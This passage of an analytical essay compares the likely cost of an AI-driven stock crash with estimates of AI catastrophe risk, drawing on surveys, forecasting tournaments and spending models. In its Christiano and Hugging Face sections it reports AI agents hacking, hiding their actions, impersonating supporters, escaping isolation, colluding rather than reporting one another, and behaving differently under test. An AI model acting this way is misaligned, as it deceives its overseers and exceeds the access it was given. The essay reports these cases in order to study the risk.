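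EPI attributes much of the difference to debt. Shareholders had funded most of the dot-com boom, so when a company such as Pets.com failed, they lost their money, but the losses mostly spread no further. The housing boom was funded by loans secured by the houses. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted, their lenders couldn't repay their own debts, and the losses spread from one institution to the next.

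Falling house prices also reduce spending more than falling share prices do. EPI estimates that people cut spending at least twice as much, and perhaps three times as much, for each dollar of housing wealth they lose as for each dollar of share wealth. It also estimates that the wealth lost after 2006 was about twice the $10 trillion in its AI example, relative to the size of the economy. About half of that loss was housing wealth, so on these figures the effect on spending was three to four times as large as in the AI example.

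EPI expects an AI crash to resemble the dot-com crash of 2001 more than the financial crisis of 2008. Its data, which run to the end of 2025, show companies paying for most of the AI boom out of their profits. That is less reassuring now that hyperscalers are selling more bonds and data-centre builders are borrowing from private lenders. In a crash now, shareholders of Microsoft or Google might see losses like those of 2001, while a pension fund that had lent to a data centre with one tenant might fare more like lenders did in 2008.

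The amounts are still much smaller than in 2008. The 14 circular deals involve $650 billion in debt, while American households owed over $10 trillion on their mortgages in 2007, when the economy was less than half its present size in dollars. AI debt would have to grow a great deal, or be hidden where defaults would be especially harmful, to do the same damage. The second possibility is harder to rule out, since the Bank of England and the BIS both say they can't see clearly who owes what.

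The damage would also depend on how governments respond. EPI argues that the 2008 financial panic ended fairly quickly, and that the long slump afterwards happened mainly because governments cut spending too soon. If that is right, a smaller crash could still do lasting harm. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that high debt and inflation have left governments much less room to support their economies than in the past.

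### Do economies really recover?

Growth returns after a recession, but output doesn't always get back to where it was heading. People who put catastrophic risk first usually say that economies recover from recessions, which is therefore only partly true. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) covers a large group of rich and poor countries and finds that most of the output lost in a financial crisis was still missing ten years later.

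If a crisis leaves output permanently 3% below its old path, and the economy grows at 2% a year, people reach each level of income about eighteen months later than they would have. The lost income adds up to an enormous sum, but their grandchildren will still be much richer than they are. Extinction, or a disaster that sends a society back to subsistence farming, would be far worse.

Some people lose far more than the average. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) found that Canadian graduates who left university in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten, mostly because these graduates moved to better employers. Those with the weakest prospects recovered more slowly.

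Financial crises also change politics. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016), in *Going to Extremes*, examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and found that the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% after a financial crisis, for example from 10% to 13%. They found no such effect after ordinary recessions. An AI crash confined to the stock market would probably not have this effect, but one that required governments to rescue lenders might. Any lasting political harm is the hardest kind of damage to include in a GDP forecast.

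Evidence from rich countries suggests that recessions lower death rates, so this list leaves out deaths. *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2024) compares parts of the United States that the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 hit hard with parts that it hit less. It estimates that the recession lowered the age-adjusted annual death rate by about 2.3%, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. About 2.5 million Americans died each year at the time, so this comes to more than 50,000 fewer deaths a year. Three-quarters of the reduction was among older people, most of whom did not have jobs. Cleaner air seems to be an important reason, because factories and traffic produce less pollution in a slump.

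Losing a job can still badly harm a worker's health, even while the population as a whole breathes cleaner air. An AI crash might also reduce pollution by less, since a drop in data-centre construction is not the same as a drop in driving and manufacturing. But the study is a strong reason not to assume that a recession in a rich country must kill people.

In poor countries, however, more infants die when incomes fall. In *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World*, Baird, Friedman and Schady (2011) used records of 1.7 million births in 59 countries and found that each 1% fall in income per person came with 0.24 to 0.40 more infant deaths per 1,000 births. In a country with a million births a year, a 2% fall in income would mean roughly 500 to 800 more infant deaths. The IMF expects that an AI crash would hurt poor countries as well as rich ones, so most of the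 deaths from an American stock market crash might be in countries that own hardly any AI shares.

### If AI works and workers stop spending

AI could also damage the economy by working as its makers promise. A company that replaces 1,000 workers who each earn $80,000 a year saves $80 million a year in wages. Those workers then spend less, but the lost spending is spread across thousands of businesses, so the company that dismissed them loses little revenue. If every company does this, demand falls for what they all sell.

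The BIS calls the long-run version of this a "demand bottleneck". Its economists simulated an economy in which AI can take over more and more tasks. Households are either workers, who spend most of their income, or owners of capital, who spend a smaller share of theirs. Companies automate another task only if they expect enough customers to make it profitable.

The simulation has four possible outcomes. If AI changes little, growth stays at 2% a year. If AI gives productivity a limited boost, growth rises by a fixed amount. If AI can improve itself and demand keeps up, growth keeps accelerating and workers' share of national income falls towards zero. In the fourth outcome, a demand bottleneck, growth rises at first, but as workers' share of income falls, there are too few customers to justify further automation. Progress stalls and growth eventually drops below 2%.

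This is a slowdown over decades, and unlike in a recession, the economy may never shrink. The outcome depends heavily on how much AI companies rely on ordinary consumers. If the companies can sell mostly to governments, rich people and one another, there may be no bottleneck at all, though that wouldn't help the workers.

In Citrini Research's scenario, which frightened stock markets in February 2026, a similar process takes only about two years. The scenario is written as a report from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak. Companies dismiss office workers and spend the savings on better AI, which replaces more office workers. Well-paid people stop spending and struggle with their mortgages, and private lenders lose money on software companies that AI has made obsolete. Output holds up for a while, but hardly any of the income reaches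 people who would spend it.

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that companies adopt new technology gradually, however quickly it improves. It also argued that a rush to automate would push up the price of computing until human workers were cheaper again. EPI makes a more general objection, though it was not writing about Citrini. When workers produce more per hour, somebody receives the extra income, and spending it creates jobs elsewhere. If they don't spend it, the government can cut interest rates or send money to people who will.

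EPI also points out that if automation eliminates jobs, productivity must rise, which allows a rough check on Citrini's numbers. Unemployment of 10.2% would mean about ten million more Americans out of work than in a normal year, or about 6% of all workers. For the rest to produce as much as everyone had before, output per worker would have to rise by about 6%, or 3% a year for two years, on top of normal growth. The most optimistic forecast EPI considers, from Goldman Sachs, is an extra 1.5% a year. EPI notes that productivity growth sped up by about that much in the late 1990s, when American workers did very well.

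So Citrini's scenario requires AI to raise productivity twice as fast as an optimistic bank expected. Most forecasters have badly underestimated AI, so this isn't a conclusive objection. But it means the scenario should show up in the statistics before it becomes a disaster, and so far there is little sign of it. The BIS finds that American industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth and somewhat slower hiring, but no large-scale job losses. Georgieva reports that employers in Asia and the Pacific want about 10% fewer people in the most exposed occupations. She also writes that there is "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, though three days earlier she had called AI's effect on employment a slow-moving tsunami.

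In a recession of this kind, the country could produce more than ever while millions of people couldn't afford to buy what it produced. After an ordinary crash, investors have lost money on data centres that nobody needs. In Citrini's scenario, the data centres are in use and there is enough income to support the unemployed, but it goes to other people.

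## How likely an AI catastrophe is and how far the estimates can be trusted

No AI system has taken control from people or killed a large part of humanity, so estimates of those risks are mostly opinions. They come from surveys of researchers, forecasting tournaments and a few well-known individuals. Evidence about current AI systems gives some reason to raise or lower them. Some estimates are for extinction, some for the death of a tenth of humanity, and some for a takeover that might leave most people alive.

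### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. In autumn 2023 they asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They worded the question in three ways and showed each respondent at most one.

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
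|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could wipe people out, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate is twice as high. A 2022 survey found the same contradiction, so it probably isn't chance. People may find a danger more believable when the question describes how it would happen.

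The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Expected loss is proportional to probability, so someone who trusted every researcher equally should use the mean, about 16%. But there are good reasons not to trust them all equally. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many machine learning experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. This may be because studying the danger makes people take it more seriously, or because worried people are more likely to study it.

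Self-selection can have a very large effect on survey estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a Harvard audience answered a slightly altered version of the first question in the table before the event began. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure.

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of low-probability events, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but 5% is still a rough opinion. The survey is better evidence that concern is common in the field, since at least 41% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more for every wording of the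 question.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to get better estimates of existential risks. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together experts on these risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants debated in teams and tried to change one another's minds.

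The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Individual forecasts of extinction varied far more than the group medians, from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

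Forecasting tournaments normally reward people who turn out to be right. This is difficult for forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody will know the answer until then and a person who correctly predicts extinction can't collect a prize. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has the same problem. Its users put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI, according to Growiec and Prettner.

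The institute's newest panel avoids one source of confusion by asking people to suppose a particular speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026. In its slow scenario, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In its rapid one, AI matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

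| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who thinks the rapid scenario has a one in three chance, and treats every other scenario as slow, should put the risk by 2100 at just under 5%. If they then learn that AI is advancing faster than expected and raise that chance to two in three, their estimate of the risk rises to about 7%, even though their view of how dangerous powerful AI is hasn't changed.

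Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, which implies about a one in three chance of one by then. They mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

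### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would run the world and even a president could not stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he considers this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

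Christiano also thinks the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them down. Two of his estimates in *Paul Christiano*, an interview (Patel, 2026), show roughly how he might arrive at this. He sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling it. Multiplying one third by one half gives about 17%. The true calculation may be more complicated, but it depends on both inputs, and someone could accept one and reject the other.

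He doubts that people could control such a system mainly because training rewards AI for getting high scores, not for wanting to help. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his example, a Claude agent in a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete its task, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, it hid what it had done, set up a second agent to pose as a user who supported the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

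Better tests may not solve the problem, because AI systems can notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also thinks a system resisting control could recruit human allies and spread confusion about whether the AI, a company or the government was to blame.

Christiano has long been a moderate among people who worry about AI. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports that he says he changed his mind because of recent events, including METR's findings at Anthropic and the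 hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month.

Christiano's estimates are still far above those of the expert panel, which gave a 1% chance of mass death by 2030 even if progress was rapid. They differ partly because a takeover needn't kill a tenth of humanity, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. The panel also answered before the events that alarmed him, but it had already assumed rapid progress, so news about speed explains only part of the gap. Christiano must also be more pessimistic than the median expert about whether people can control very powerful AI, and this part of his argument has the least direct evidence.

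Christiano thinks the world may face a 10% chance of catastrophe in a single year. If he is right, the risk is well beyond what regulators normally accept. Many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is the best public evidence on how soon very powerful AI might arrive. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. In public, they relied on an Anthropic index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of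 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4.

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

The researchers themselves must be working much more than twice as fast, argues Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

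1. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply 60% of it and computing power 40%, doubling the total without extra computing power means improving algorithms about 2.7 times as fast.
2. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about seven times.
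3. The easiest discoveries go first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra's very uncertain guess is that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten.

Anthropic's employees say about twelve, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. Their agreement is weak support because the programmers in METR's early-2025 experiment believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

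If faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, the acceleration could continue. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR also seems not to have been looking for evidence of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

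Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The published figures mostly concern tasks with clear right answers, which are easier to train AI on than most real work. Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

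Fast progress doesn't show that an AI system would try to seize power or that people would fail to stop it. METR treats the speed of progress and the risk of catastrophe as separate questions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Faster progress makes catastrophe more likely mainly by leaving less time. If two years of progress now take one, safety researchers have half as long to find and fix each problem.

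### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what AI agents might do when nobody is watching. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in hacking Hugging Face over several days. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

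*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on the investigation, says that at least twenty agents asked themselves whether to join the attack or other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but there is no evidence that any agent did. A safety plan that relies on some AI agents to report others would have failed here.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. They were also taking a hacking test, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been if they had been processing invoices. Nothing suggests that they were seeking lasting power. The attack resembles the cyberattacks and loss of control in California's definition of a catastrophe, but it came nowhere near causing 50 deaths.

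How much the attack should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose an incident like this is three times as likely in a world heading for an AI takeover as in one that isn't. By Bayes' rule, a person who started at 5% should now be at about 14%, and one who started at 0.4% should be at about 1.2%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than ten.

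People also disagree about the factor of three. Zvi Mowshowitz's 2026 blog post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* describes the events as "exactly what has been predicted" by those who fear a takeover. A sceptic could reply that agents trained to get high scores will cheat whether or not they would ever seize power, so the factor should be close to one. This is a fair point about motive, but the attack also showed that hundreds of agents could escape their isolation and cooperate. A takeover would probably require both abilities, and before July many people would have doubted that AI had them. Even so, Cotra considers METR's acceleration finding a much bigger reason to revise estimates of AI risk.

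### Does a good forecasting record help?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is more bullish on AI than most people, had expected it to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

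Superforecasters may have learned from this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

People who were right about AI progress are not necessarily right about catastrophe, because a forecast of catastrophe has at least three parts: whether very powerful AI arrives, whether people lose control of it, and whether this kills a great many of them. Todd's scores test only the first. Someone who gives the three parts 20%, 10% and 50% gets an overall risk of 1%. Learning that powerful AI is certain to arrive should raise that to 5%, but a good record of predicting benchmark scores doesn't justify raising it further.

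In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems did it that July. But participants who made better short-term forecasts overall were neither more nor less worried about long-term risk. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk therefore deserve less trust than their reputation suggests, and so do the high estimates of people who predicted AI's progress.

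The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the risk. Even if Christiano's 10% estimate for the coming year is right, there will most likely be no catastrophe. His estimate of about a 50% chance of takeover if development continues at full speed for three years is easier to test. Three such years without a takeover would be about twice as likely on a sceptic's view as on his, which would be useful evidence but far from conclusive.

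### What interest rates imply

Financial markets can be used to estimate people's beliefs about AI without asking anyone for a probability. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed this method in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They argue that people would save less if they expected either explosive growth or extinction, because they would expect to be much richer soon or to die before they could spend their savings. Less saving would leave less money to lend, which would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation).

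Economists often write this as:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and δ is zero, then r is 3%. If g were 20% instead, r would be 21%. Chow and colleagues use data from many countries to argue that higher growth expectations raise long-term real rates.

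A risk of extinction lowers the chance that a bond will be worth anything to its owner, so investors demand a higher return. If they think there is a 50% chance that everyone will die within three years, and no danger after that, a ten-year bond must pay twice as much if they survive, which takes an extra 7.2% a year.

| What investors believe | Extra annual yield on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance that everyone dies within three years | 7.2 points |
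| A 10% chance that everyone dies within one year | 1.1 points |
| A 5% chance of extinction, spread evenly over a century | 0.05 points |

In late 2025, inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds paid a little under 2% a year above inflation, and ordinary ten-year bonds paid about 4%. An extra 7 points would have pushed ordinary yields above 11%. The IMF was worried about yields in October 2026, but they haven't risen by that much. Bond investors plainly don't expect 20% growth soon, or believe there is a 50% chance that everyone will die. It is much harder to tell whether they believe in a 10% risk next year, because yields often move by a point for other reasons, such as government borrowing. The test also can't distinguish the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% from zero.

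The test has other weaknesses. Fear of a takeover that left people alive and able to use their savings would not affect rates in the same way as fear of extinction. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down even if they also expected rapid growth. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), found that long-term yields fell on average after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In their simple model, this means investors either lowered their growth expectations or came to think extreme outcomes less likely, but fear of losing work might also explain the fall.

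Investors can also be wrong. Traders normally correct a market's mistakes because they can profit from doing so, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A trader who expects extinction can profit only if others panic and bond prices fall while there is still time to spend the money. Ordinary people who share this fear could borrow and spend now, but few banks would lend them enough to affect the market.

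Low interest rates are therefore decent evidence that investors don't expect a catastrophe soon, and weaker evidence that they are right. Professional investors follow AI closely, but many experts who also followed it closely underestimated it.

### Comparison with the evidence on crashes

Economists are bad at predicting which year a crash or recession will come, but they have seen enough of both to know roughly how often they happen. Two people who disagree about the AI boom might put the chance of a recession within two years at 25% and 50%. In the 2022 tournament, participants' estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of several hundred thousand, and there is no historical average to narrow the gap.

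Putting the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in a million requires near certainty either that AI will never become powerful enough or that people will keep it under control. The first is hard to justify because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and the second because of the Hugging Face attack. Christiano's estimate of about 50% requires both very fast progress and a failure of control within three years, and the evidence for fast progress is much better than the evidence for a failure of control. Estimates between 1% and 10% for the century avoid overconfidence in either direction, but anyone who uses one should check whether their decision would change at the other end of that range.

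Better evidence may come from disasters much smaller than the ones people most fear. If AI causes an event that kills 50 people, investigators can study how it happened and whether anyone could have stopped it. They still wouldn't know how often such failures grow into something that kills millions.

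## Putting both losses in the same unit

A recession mostly reduces people's incomes, while a catastrophe kills people, so we need a common unit to compare their expected losses (the size of each loss multiplied by its probability). Economists often use consumption (what households spend on goods and services) and ask how much of it people would give up to avoid a danger. Suppose someone who spends $56,000 a year, the American average in 2023, would give up $560 every year to eliminate recessions. Recessions then cost that person 1% of consumption.

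### The cost of ordinary ups and downs

Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, arrived at a far smaller figure, about a twentieth of 1%, or $28 a year for the same person. Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate, gave the paper in 2003 as president of the American Economic Association. He imagined a consumer whose spending fluctuates around a rising trend, and asked how much that person would pay for a perfectly smooth path with the same average. The answer is approximately:

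λ = ½ × γ × σ²

Here λ is the share of consumption the person would give up, σ is the typical size of the swings, and γ is risk aversion, or how strongly the person dislikes uncertainty. American consumption between 1947 and 2001 typically differed from its trend by 3.2%. With γ at 1, λ is ½ × 0.032², or 0.05%. Economists use values of γ up to about 4, which would raise λ to 0.2%.

The cost is so small because good years make up for nearly all the harm of bad ones. Someone with a γ of 1 who spends $103.20 one year and $96.80 the next is as well off as someone who spends $99.95 in both.

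Lucas's method assumes that a recession never lowers the trend itself, but Cerra and Saxena found that financial crises often do. If output stays 3% below its old path for good, people lose 3% of their consumption every year, sixty times Lucas's figure. *The Cost of Business Cycles Under Endogenous Growth* argues that if ordinary fluctuations slow long-run growth, their cost is about a hundred times Lucas's original estimates.

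He also spread the losses evenly over everyone, and warned that this could badly understate the cost. Suppose a recession cuts total consumption by 3%. If everyone loses 3%, the harm is modest. If 6% of people lose half their consumption and the rest lose nothing, the total loss is the same, but the harm is greater. People who didn't know which group they would be in would find this as bad as a certain loss of 4% if γ is 1, or 11% if γ is 4. Recessions look more like the second case, because most workers keep their jobs.

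Lucas's data also contain no depression. He said the problem of preventing depressions "has been solved, for all practical purposes" five years before the financial system nearly collapsed.

### The cost of rare disasters

*Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs* (Barro, 2009) finds that society would willingly give up around 20% of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters like the Great Depression and the world wars, compared with about 1.5% to eliminate ordinary economic fluctuations.

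Barro counted falls in output per person of at least 15% as disasters. Based on twentieth-century data, a country had about a 1.7% chance of entering one each year, and the average fall was 29%. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of about 0.5% of GDP a year. Barro treated the losses as permanent, so they accumulate. A country that avoided an average loss of 0.5% every year would be about 22% richer after 40 years than it would otherwise have been. Risk aversion of 3 to 4 raises the value of avoiding disasters further, because losing income hurts people more when they have less of it.

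Barro's main evidence for these assumptions comes from the stock market. Shares have historically earned much more than safe bonds, which suggests that investors demand a large reward for bearing risk. Lucas's consumer hardly minds risk and wouldn't demand that reward, but Barro's would, because shares do worst in disasters. This evidence is indirect because shares may pay well for other reasons too, but it counts against treating economic risk as trivial.

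Avoiding an AI crash would be worth a share of Barro's 20% figure only to the extent that the crash might turn into a depression, so the figure is not an estimate of what a crash would cost. Neither the 2001 recession nor the one that began in 2007 came near his 15% threshold.

### The price of a small risk of death

To express deaths in the same unit, economists look at what people pay for small improvements in safety. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a measure that lowers their individual risk of dying by one in 10,000. Together they pay $10 million and can expect one fewer death. American regulators use about that sum as the "value of a statistical life". It is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

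Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this price to extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If people will face this risk once in the next 20 years, they should be willing to pay about 5% of GDP a year to eliminate it.

Jones also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that nobody knows whether this was the right amount. People who stayed at home protected themselves directly, which they can't do by funding AI safety.

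### Jones's rule for spending

Safety spending rarely removes a whole risk, so Jones asks how far each dollar reduces it. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If nobody goes extinct, the person enjoys the rest of life, which is worth V today. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × V

Here u is the satisfaction that comes from consumption. At the best level of spending, the last dollar gives up as much satisfaction now as it adds in expected future life:

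u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

Jones then multiplies both sides by x and divides by u′(c) × c. Writing s for the share of income spent on safety, so that x/c equals s/(1 − s), he gets:

s/(1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of remaining life

The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is V, measured in years of consumption.

Jones uses numbers that he considers low. He assumes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current size, an elasticity of 0.01. He multiplies this by a 1% risk of extinction and by the value of remaining life, which he puts at 180 years of consumption, to get 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. He concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile, without counting future generations.

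The elasticity is the weakest of the three inputs. Nobody has measured it, and the answer is proportional to it. The elasticity also depends on how much society already spends, because raising a tiny budget by 1% achieves almost nothing.

### The fuller model and a problem with its units

Jones's fuller model replaces the fixed elasticity with an assumption about how quickly extra spending becomes less effective. At baseline, the chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. Risk aversion is 2, and the discount rate is 1% a year.

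With these numbers, Jones found that society should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations, varying the extinction risk between 0% and 2% and the other main inputs over similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was zero in 33% of the runs.

These figures come from a March 2025 draft. The abstract of Jones's published chapter still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school after the chapter came out, repeats the average of just over 8% and the third of runs at zero, so the main results seem unchanged.

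But the baseline result fails a simple check. In the draft, removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so nobody should spend that much.

The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units. The model measures income and spending over ten-year periods, but enters the value of life as if 180 years of consumption were 180 ten-year periods. The draft reduces the 180 to about 120 because people will be ten years older by then, but this doesn't remove the mismatch. If the units matched, the value of life would be a tenth as large relative to income, so the risk would have to be ten times as high to justify the same spending.

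| Extinction risk over ten years | Best yearly spending, as in the draft | Best yearly spending, in matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | Nothing |
| 1% | 15.8% | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | About 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | About 40% | 15.8% |

The same problem affects Jones's condition for spending nothing, which he writes approximately as:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP is the value of removing the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP, T is the number of years in the period, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. At baseline, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so Jones concludes that society should spend a lot. With matching units, T drops out and the product is 0.3, which means society should spend nothing. Most of the simulations, rather than a third, would then recommend no spending.

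The same correction applies to the simple rule. Its 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP, so spreading it over a decade gives 0.18% a year, or about $60 billion a year for the United States.

Jones's broader claim that governments spend too little on AI safety could still be right. In a later presentation, Jones suggests that $100 billion a year would be easy to justify, which comes to $1 trillion over ten years. The lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion at $10 million each, so the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a 1% risk. Under the baseline assumption about how effective spending is, it would lower the risk by only 0.01 points. But the first projects a government funds should be its best ones, and they could easily be three times as effective as that assumption implies. Whether spending a few tenths of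 a percent of GDP is justified therefore depends on how good those projects are, but spending 8% or 16% would be justified only if the risk were much higher than Jones assumes.

### A recession compared with extinction

We can compare the two losses directly when both are measured in years of consumption. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession that cuts everyone's consumption by 5% for one year. The expected loss is 30% × 5%, or 1.5% of a year's consumption. If remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, a chance of extinction of about one in 12,000 (1.5% ÷ 180) carries the same expected loss.

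AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, which had no time limit, is 600 times that threshold, while a one in a million risk is about an eightieth of it. People who put extinction risk at 1% and people who put it at 10% should therefore agree on the ranking, even though they would want very different budgets for AI safety. Both should disagree with someone who puts it at one in a million.

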